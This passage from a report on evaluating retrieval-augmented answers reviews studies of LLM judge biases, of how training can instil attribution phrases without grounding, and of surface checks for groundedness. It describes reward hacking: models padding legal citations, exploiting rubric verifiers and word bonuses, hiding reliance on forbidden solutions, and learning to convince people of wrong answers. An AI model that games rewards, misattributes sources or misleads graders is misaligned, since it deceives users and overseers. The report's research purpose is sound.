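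All six judges favoured texts with the newer date. For factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled 2025, and it never mentioned the date. For creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points, also without mentioning the date. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 46 and 57 per cent of their explanations for factual answers, but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. They also favoured the newer label for creative texts, where they hardly mentioned the date.

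Authorship labels had smaller effects. Judges tended to prefer answers labelled as human to those labelled as coming from a language model, and on factual questions they preferred an "expert" label to a "human" one. Swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels on factual answers moved GPT-4o's choices by only 6 points. The judges mentioned authorship in at most 2 per cent of their explanations.

These labels are not citations. A date may also be relevant to a factual answer, so a preference for newer answers is harder to call an error there than in fiction. But the experiment shows that a judge's explanation can omit something that changed its verdict. Developers who want to know whether their judge rewards citations would do better to add and remove citations, as Ye and colleagues did, than to search its explanations for the word "source".

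### When the reference contradicts the judge

Even a judge that ignores decoration can err by comparing the answer with the wrong thing. In many question-answering tests, the judge receives a reference answer and decides whether the candidate answer agrees with it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the reference contradicts the judge's parametric memory.

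The researchers took questions from four public collections and replaced the reference answers with incorrect ones. For each question, they had GPT-4o write two candidate answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. The judge should grade each candidate only on whether it matches the reference supplied. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the supplied reference and the candidate answer both name Bing Russell. The candidate should therefore pass, but the judge rejects it and gives Shere Khan as the correct answer.

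The largest effects came from school-level science questions with a randomly chosen replacement. When the references were the original ones, the six judges in the table graded between 92.7 and 99.0 per cent of the answers correctly. With replaced references, their accuracy depended on which candidate they were grading:

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the replaced reference | Rejected the original answer, which contradicted it |
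|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected 86 per cent of the answers it should have accepted. Qwen2.5 72B more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77 per cent of the original answers even though they contradicted the reference in its prompt.

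Further tests suggest that the judge's memory causes this loss of accuracy. When the researchers replaced the reference answer with the judge's own mistaken answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on the randomly altered science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because the reasoning let it recall the true answer and overrule the reference.

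Random replacements are often absurd, and plausible ones caused smaller losses. GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on the science questions when the wrong answer was plausible, and step-by-step reasoning helped slightly in that case. An outdated document is more like a plausible replacement than a random one. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests, with either kind of replacement. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better, which fits their comparisons of size within model families, but the GPT-5 result shows that not all strong judges share the weakness. They tested no model newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

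A judge that checks an answer against a retrieved passage faces a similar task. If it relies on its memory instead of the passage, it may reject a false claim that the passage supports, as with answer D about the pump, or accept a true claim that the passage does not support, as with the free shipping in answer C. The second error would hide answers that came from the answering model's memory, which canary questions are meant to reveal.

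This remains an inference, because Lee and colleagues used short reference answers and no passages. A full passage may persuade a judge more than a bare name, or it may be harder to compare with the claim. The problem should be worst for well-known public facts. Direct tests with passages are needed to measure how accurately judges check support in practice.

### True claims with false citations

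Citations also change how models respond to claims in their prompts. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built a benchmark of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They paired true and false claims with both real and fake citations, and also presented the claims without any citation. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, received the correct label for each claim and decided whether the tested model's response contained a hallucination. The seven tested models responded to claims rather than grading answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about judges.

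Invented citations made several models hallucinate more on true claims and less on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated in 32.13 per cent of its responses to true claims without a citation and in 47.11 per cent when an invented citation accompanied them. On false claims, an invented citation lowered its rate by 6.52 points. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. If models simply deferred to citations, an invented one should raise the rate on false claims but not on true ones, so the pattern looks more like a tendency to reject cited claims than deference. In the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, invented citations raised the rate on false claims too, by up to 4.57 points. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference to any model, which is also hard to explain by deference.

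Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. But their grader recorded only whether a response contained a hallucination, so the rates don't show how many of these errors were denials. They also write that true claims with invented citations were the worst condition for every model, but their figures contradict this for two of the seven. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24.14 per cent of true claims with invented citations and 42.24 per cent of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16.28 and 19.40 per cent.

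It is safer to conclude that adding a citation can change a model's response to the same claim, and that the direction of the change depends on the model. Real citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims in six of the seven models. For general-knowledge claims, though, the "real" citations came from papers in other fields and had nothing to do with the claim. The tests included recent small models such as GPT-5.4 mini but none of the largest models of 2026.

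### The phrase without a citation

None of these studies measures the effect of a phrase such as "based on the provided context" on its own. The Search Arena votes concern links to particular pages. Ye and colleagues added books, quotations and web addresses, and Marioriyad and colleagues added labels for dates and authors.

Khurana and colleagues came closest to testing this by comparing different ways of wording a citation. Opening with "According to [source]" had the highest or second-highest hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful format in six. But their opening always names a source, and it appears in the prompt rather than in the model's own answer. The result therefore doesn't firmly show whether the generic phrase would make a judge more likely to accept an answer, less likely, or neither.

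To test whether attribution phrases sway graders, researchers would need two versions of the same answer, with identical claims and citation markers, only one of which opens with such a phrase. They could randomly assign each reader one version and ask how much they trust it, and give LLM judges both versions, with and without the retrieved passages. Including both supported and unsupported answers would show whether the phrase makes errors harder to notice or just makes every answer sound more reliable.

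## How do models learn the phrase without the grounding?

After a language model has learned to predict general text, developers train it further to answer questions. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns to write answers that graders would prefer. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to a question, which a program or another model scores, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning too.

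Each of these methods could teach a model to write "based on the provided context" without teaching it to keep to the context. But as of October 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate how a RAG model learns the phrase without the grounding. The argument that imitation training can cause this is therefore based on arithmetic, and the evidence for the other methods comes from related features such as citations, legal terms and single words. The models trained in the experiments had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and frontier models were used only as judges.

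### Copying the phrase at a fixed rate

In imitation training, the model predicts an example answer one token at a time. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 95 per cent of the example answers open with an attribution phrase, and that this rate is the same whether or not the context holds the answer. If the model opens with the phrase with probability p, its average loss on that choice is:

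L(p) = −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.95, whether or not the context answers the question. A model that used the phrase more often in grounded answers than in ungrounded ones would have a higher loss. Suppose 80 per cent of the examples are grounded, and the model uses the phrase in 99 per cent of grounded answers but only 79 per cent of ungrounded ones. It still uses the phrase 95 per cent of the time overall, but its average loss is 0.252 instead of 0.199 (with natural logarithms). Further training would move it back towards the uniform rate.

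What a model learns depends on its training examples. If developers answer every unanswerable question with a refusal, the model can learn to use the phrase only where the context helps. It is rarely easy to tell from a published data set whether its examples would have this effect. In *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), which describes a model of 1 billion parameters, 36.9 per cent of the reference answers contain wording such as "The article states that". One of these answers lists medicines "mentioned by the author", so the wording may echo a question about the article. A model that imitated such answers could learn to use the phrase when a question mentions a text, whether or not the text supports the answer.

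Models may also absorb citation habits from general text. Wikipedia editors mark unsourced statements with the label "Citation needed". *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared which sentences people and models chose as needing a citation. Every model except a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose sentences with this label substantially more often than people did, and two large models exceeded the human rate by more than 25 per cent. The paper suggests that the models had seen the label often in training. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not test it.

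Imitation training also gives every token the same weight. Answers A and B about the pump differ only in "twelve months" and "two years", so a model that predicts the rest of the sentence correctly has a low loss even if it gets the warranty wrong. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) addressed a larger version of this problem in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. Their examples from Chinese court records averaged 3,922 tokens of reasoning and 902 tokens of final answer, so the reasoning dominated the loss. Giving the two parts equal weight raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a legal benchmark from 0.740 to 0.767. They did not study attribution phrases, but the gain shows that a model trained with equal weight on every token may not learn the most important words best.

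### What the phrase then tells a reader

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer is grounded once a reader has seen the phrase:

Pr(grounded | phrase) = Pr(phrase | grounded) × Pr(grounded) / Pr(phrase)

Suppose again that 80 per cent of a system's answers are grounded. If the phrase opens 95 per cent of both grounded and ungrounded answers, the chance that an answer with the phrase is grounded is 0.95 × 0.80 / 0.95, which is still 80 per cent. If it opens 95 per cent of grounded answers but only 50 per cent of ungrounded ones, the chance rises to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.10), or about 88 per cent.

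| Ungrounded answers with the phrase | Chance of grounding if the phrase is present | Chance of grounding if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |

The phrase is informative only if its rate differs between grounded and ungrounded answers. If a system used it in 10 per cent of each, the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is grounded would also stay at 80 per cent. In the second row, the phrase's absence is a much stronger signal than its presence, because few grounded answers lack it.

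These percentages are invented for illustration. Calculating them for a real product would require recording how each answer opens and whether the passages support it.

### Learning from graders' choices

Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same question. Graders choose the better answer in each pair, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a reward, a number used to predict their choices. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models usually have the same Bradley-Terry form as the model of readers' votes, with rewards in place of strengths. The difference between two answers' rewards is then the logarithm of the odds that graders prefer the first answer.

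Suppose two answers are identical except that one opens with an attribution phrase, and graders choose that one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring that answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the graders did not compare the answers with the passages, their choices would not teach the reward model to withhold the extra 0.41 from an unsupported answer.

Training the language model against this score can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. For two answers that differ only in the phrase, the best solution multiplies the starting odds of using it by exp(0.41/β), or about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that began by using the phrase half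 the time would end up using it in 98 per cent of its answers, even though the graders preferred it only 60 to 40. Real training usually stops before this optimum. The survey describes the same process for an authoritative tone and for formatting.

Whether graders reward the look of sourcing depends on who they are. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters on the public search site favoured answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that, for scientific questions, people preferred fewer citations but a wider variety of them. Language models acting as judges had some stronger preferences about citations than people did, even though they could not see the sources, and these preferences varied with the model and the data. A developer who replaces human graders with a language model may therefore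 train a model to cite differently.

A reward model also can't detect which source an answer relied on, because its only input is the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the consequences with multiple-choice mathematics problems. Each prompt contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. When the researchers replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 18.8 percentage points, so the model had been using the original. They then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and used a reward model to select the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of answers in which the model acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The selected answers still depended on the solution, since accuracy was 15.0 points lower without it.

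Besides that selection test, the researchers trained models on the reward model's rankings, using both these problems and sentences that invited gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the models came to depend more on the forbidden information, while their admissions of using it rose by less or fell. The reward model has the same difficulty with these answers, which hid a source they relied on, as with false attribution phrases, which credit a source the answer did not use.

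### A disputed experiment on misleading graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the version of preference training that uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. In the question-answering part, a model based on Llama 2 7B had to choose between two possible answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice.

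Researchers trained the model against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about text passages and one based on votes from a general chat site. They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question answering, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

| | Reward model for this task | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
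| Rise in the share of answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues concluded that it had become better at convincing people but not at the task. One wrong answer, about the funding of open-access journals, begins "First, here are some context" and continues with statistics formatted as quotations. The researchers classify this evidence as fabricated, but an evaluator accepted it, writing that the statement and statistics showed the answer to be correct. The model had also invented evidence before training, but the evaluators found the later inventions more convincing.

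In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the experiment behind these figures. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and repeated one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They also discuss problems in both question-answering set-ups and a separate programming task, but repeating one experiment does not settle what the others would show. They do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 results are weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training does so.

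### How reinforcement learning can magnify a small bonus

In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. If answer i receives reward r_i, and the group has mean reward m and standard deviation s, the *advantage* of that answer is:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

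Suppose the model writes four equally wrong answers about the pump's labour cover, and two of them open with an attribution phrase that earns a bonus b. This bonus could come from a slight, unintended bias in the judge that scores the answers. The rewards are b, b, 0 and 0. Their mean and population standard deviation are both b/2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

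The software can change this slightly. Dividing by the sample standard deviation gives advantages of about ±0.87. Many programs also add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the bonus is about as small as the constant.

The bonus has much less influence when the answers also differ in correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the phrase earns 0.1, and the group contains one answer of each kind:

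| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Correct, without it | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, without it | 0 | −1.09 |

Correctness now almost entirely determines which answer scores higher. The attribution phrase has its full effect when the answers would otherwise tie, for example on a question the model always gets wrong. Random variation in a judge's scores would also weaken the effect.

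Once all four wrong answers include the phrase, they receive the same reward and every advantage is zero, so the reward neither strengthens nor removes the phrase. If the model later omits it from one answer, that answer has an advantage of −1.73 and the other three have +0.58, so training restores the habit. A penalty for moving away from the starting model could discourage the phrase, but not if imitation training had already made it common. Rewarding only correct answers removes the bonus for the phrase, though a correct answer from memory still earns the full reward.

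### Rewards for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a reward based entirely on surface features. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each relative to the model's answers before training. Correctness was not part of the reward. They then compared the original and trained models on 320 other questions.

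| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of answers with a final yes or no in the required form | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and an answer without this line counted as wrong. The trained model usually left the line out, which explains the whole fall in accuracy. It is unclear whether the model kept its legal ability. The figure of 0.657 comes from about 35 answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 79 per cent. In a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy among completed answers fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, but the trained model completed only five.

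Sahoo and Shenk call this "strategic abstention". They also present a proof that, under certain assumptions, leaving out the answer is the best response to a reward that doesn't penalize it. However, their logs support a simpler explanation. The program stopped each answer at 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the program may have stopped the model before it could write the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without repeating the evaluation with a higher limit. They also did only one training run, on one model.

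The citations were of little use. A program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers to the set of 84 questions, and five of them were *Boxx v. Long*. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The researchers did not check the names against a database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

Hu and colleagues rewarded both correctness and the proportion of an answer's citations that referred to real Chinese statutes. A model can raise this proportion by repeating real citations. An answer that cites three real statutes and one invented one scores 3/4, but if it cites each real statute three times, it scores 9/10 with the invented one still there.

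The trained model behaved similarly. Its score for real citations rose from 0.542 to 0.934, and its citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. It mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21. Its score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. When the researchers instead turned off the extra reward once it stopped helping and returned to the best earlier version of the model, citations rose only to 4.27 per answer and the score for applying statutes reached 0.681. Neither legal experiment tested a RAG system, but in both, citations increased without a matching improvement in the answers.

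### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

For open-ended questions, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model called the verifier judges which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. A rubric for the pump question might require the answer to give the labour term and attribute it to the warranty passage. A verifier that checks only superficially could credit answer B because it mentions both labour and the passage.

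In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mistakes matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. During training, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the answers met the criteria that the verifier had newly started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

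With the weak verifier, the proportion of wrong new credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Two larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on medical questions with the weak verifier.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave an answer credit. The most common cause, at 32.9 per cent, was that the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. In another 21.1 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. In 17.9 per cent, the verifier inferred a claim that the answer never made. The two verifiers made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. None of the categories concerns attribution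 phrases, but the mistakes resemble those of a reader who sees such a phrase and the right subject and assumes the rest.

A more accurate verifier did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Only 8.6 per cent depended on whether claims were true or something undesirable was absent. On medical questions, after training with the strong verifier, the three judge models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85.

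The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubric's emphasis on content caused this, but they did not test the idea by training a model on a rebalanced rubric. If a rubric gave credit for naming a source without checking it, adding an attribution phrase would be one of the easiest ways to earn it.

### A bonus for particular words

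Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest available experiment on rewarding a phrase by itself, though it did not involve retrieved documents. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and two judges. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and the other added 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a fixed layout. Keeping the two scores separate let the researchers see when the model began to gain the bonus at the expense of quality.

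When models received a bonus for particular words, the total reward kept rising while the quality score stalled or fell, on both instruction-following and health questions. On a separate test of instruction following, the model trained with the bonus scored 27.3, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus and 31.7 for the original model.

In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit the word bonus at about step 116, the layout bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. This order matched how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. The chosen words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in poor ones, while self-praise appeared less often. The researchers suggest that training on quality at first strengthens features that tend to come with good answers, so the model finds those bonuses sooner. A bonus for blessing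 phrases did not make them spread in the instruction-following run, perhaps because the model hardly ever wrote them and so had little chance to discover the reward.

If this explanation is right, a model should quickly learn that attribution phrases earn a bonus, because they are easy to write and a model that has imitated RAG answers already uses them in many of its good answers. This prediction is untested, and the word experiment's fixed bonus of 0.5 may be far larger or more consistent than any preference a real judge has for the phrase.

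## What do surface-form checks measure, and what do they miss?

A *surface-form check* tests an answer's wording or format, so an answer can pass it without any support from the passage. The training experiments used such checks to reward citations, legal terms and chosen words. Developers also use them to inspect finished answers, because a short program can process thousands of answers with little computation and gives the same result each time. Some reliably catch particular faults, such as links to pages that never existed. But except when confirming quotations, none of them shows that a source says what the answer attributes to it.

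### Phrases and citation markers

The crudest check searches for words such as "based on the provided context". All four pump answers contain the phrase and pass, including answer B, which gives the wrong labour term. A well-supported answer without the phrase fails. A developer can raise the pass rate to nearly 100 per cent by telling the model to open every answer this way, even if the claims don't improve. The other checks look at the rest of the answer, so later pump examples omit the phrase.

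Counting citation markers tends to favour answers that make more claims. If every claim about the pump ended with a marker, answers A, B and D would have one each and C would have two, including one on its unsupported claim about free shipping. More citations also don't mean better ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with web search on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent did not work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, of which 4.2 per cent did not work.

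A more useful program checks that each marker points to a passage the system supplied. If there are three passages, a marker numbered 4 is certainly wrong. All four pump answers would pass, because the passage they cite exists.

### Working links

For answers based on the open web, the equivalent check is whether a cited link opens. In another test, Rao and colleagues checked 53,090 links from ten commercial systems and found that 5.4 to 18.5 per cent were dead, depending on the system. They counted a dead link as a real page that had disappeared if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as invented if it did not. By this measure, 3.0 to 13.3 per cent of each system's links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of these links may point to real pages that it never copied.

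Developers can fix dead links more easily if they know whether the pages once existed or the system made up the addresses. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to write a long report, led to pages that had once existed, so the agent probably needed a fresher index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models were making addresses up.

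The same researchers then gave three models an 83-line Python link checker and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few fixes for hallucination are as simple or as effective, though the checker could not classify between 10 and 20 per cent of the links, often because websites blocked automated visits.

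However, a model can replace a dead link with a live one that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on research questions and tested each citation in three ways. A program checked whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

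| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too low. When several sentences preceded a citation, the researchers applied it to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. They also counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and they reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. But these limitations are unlikely to fully explain why almost all the links open while about half the cited pages support the claim.

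### Quotations, numbers and shared words

Searching a passage for an exact string verifies a quotation, but not the claim beside it. Numbers are harder to check because the same value can describe different things. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, compares the numbers in those papers with thousands of recorded experimental results. Many of the results share the same value, so the main difficulty is working out which result a number refers to. The ultrasound answer in RAGTruth had a similar problem.

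Word-overlap checks compare the whole answer with the passage. The simplest version calculates the share of the answer's words that also appear in the passage, and a stricter version does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. The table shows both scores for the pump answers and for a correct paraphrase, "The maker pays labour costs for a year".

| Answer | Words found in the passage | Word pairs found | Does the passage support it? |
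|---|---|---|---|
| A: labour is covered for twelve months | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| B: labour is covered for two years | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | No |
| C: labour is covered for twelve months, and the pump ships free | 8 of 11 | 5 of 10 | Only the labour claim |
| D: same words as A, but now out of date | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 4 of 8 | 0 of 7 | Yes |

Answer B ties with A on single words and misses only one word pair, "for two", because the passage has "of two years". If the passage had read "Parts are covered for two years", B would have scored 5 of 5 on word pairs and still been wrong. The correct paraphrase scores far below B, so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts B.

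Researchers have often graded answers automatically by measuring their word overlap with a reference answer, usually with a family of measures called ROUGE. These grades can also serve as the labels for which answers are wrong when researchers test a hallucination detector. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE with human judgements and found high recall but extremely low precision, meaning that it flagged most of the hallucinations but also many acceptable answers. The measured performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9 per cent when the researchers evaluated them with methods closer to human judgement.

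### Embedding similarity

An embedding model can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the passage. It turns each text into a vector, as the retriever does, and the check measures the angle between two vectors u and v with *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

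Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first two might represent a sentence's subject, such as pumps and warranties, and the third might distinguish a term of twelve months from one of two years. If A were (10, 10, 1) and B were (10, 10, −1), their cosine similarity would be 199/201, or about 0.99, because the shared subject outweighs the disagreement. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single one rarely has such a clear meaning, but a shared subject can still outweigh a disagreement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the similarity between a reference answer and its negation was the second highest among the sentences compared.

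This is mostly an advantage for retrieval, because a search for the length of the labour cover should find the right passage whatever the length is. But comparing the answer with the passage by embedding largely repeats the check that retrieval already made, which is whether the passage is on the right subject. Answers A and D match a sentence of the pump passage word for word, so they would score almost exactly 1. B would probably score slightly lower, and C might well score lower than B because it introduces a new subject, shipping.

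### A threshold that catches 95 per cent of hallucinations

A developer who uses similarity as a check has to decide which scores are too low. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set this threshold by conformal calibration and measured how many good answers it rejected. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, with no journal or conference listed.

The check averaged three scores. One measured the embedding similarity between the answer and the closest sentence in the context, another measured word overlap, and the third came from an entailment model. If a higher score means that an answer looks better supported, the calibration works as follows:

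1. Choose the share of hallucinations to catch, 1 − α. Here it was 95 per cent, so α = 0.05.
2. Score n answers that are known to be hallucinations and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or below the threshold.

For HaluEval, a collection of answers written by ChatGPT, n was 629, so the threshold was the 599th lowest score. If new hallucinations come from the same source as the old ones, each has at least a 95 per cent chance of scoring at or below the threshold. This guarantee does not cover the *false positive rate*, which is the share of supported answers that the check flags as hallucinations.

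| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha replaced the answer with one from another document | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |

The check worked perfectly on the artificial errors because they were answers taken from other documents, which are usually about something else. A developer who tested it only on such errors would think it ready for use. On HaluEval, it caught 94.5 per cent of the hallucinations but also flagged every supported answer. About one hallucination in twenty looked better supported than any supported answer, and flagging 95 per cent of all answers at random would have worked slightly better.

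An average can hide this problem. On HaluEval, the entailment score alone was higher for the supported answer in about 81 per cent of random pairs of a supported answer and a hallucination. But some hallucinations scored almost 1, so catching 95 per cent of the hallucinations meant flagging every answer that scored below about 0.999, including nearly all the supported ones. Sinha attributes such convincing errors to training on human preferences, but did not compare models before and after that training.

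The other two results are less certain. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 supported answers, so its 95 per cent interval runs from 77 to 95 per cent. In WikiBio, 92 per cent of the texts contained hallucinations, which left few supported texts to test.

Sinha also tested an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 HaluEval examples, and it wrongly flagged only 7 per cent of the supported answers. The preprint lists this figure beside the other methods' rates at 95 per cent detection, but the comparison is uneven because the judge output only "faithful" or "hallucination", not a score with a threshold that could be set to catch 95 per cent of hallucinations. Even with a lower detection target, however, Sinha reports that the embedding methods still flagged more than 90 per cent of the supported answers. The judge took 1.8 seconds per answer, against 12 milliseconds for the embedding methods. Its cost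 is unclear, because the preprint gives both $15 and about $0.10 per thousand answers.

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on the share of unsupported claims among those a system keeps. *CiteGuard* uses it this way and withholds the other claims. But calibration only sets the score threshold for keeping a claim. If the score ranks B above a correct paraphrase, no threshold can keep the paraphrase and reject B.

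### When a surface check becomes the score

A team may report one of these checks as a "groundedness score", which most readers would take to mean the share of claims that the sources support. The number can stay high while support collapses. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two models could make before writing a report:

| Model and maximum tool calls | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
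|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 2 calls | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4, 150 calls | 99.2% | 99.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2 calls | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 150 calls | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

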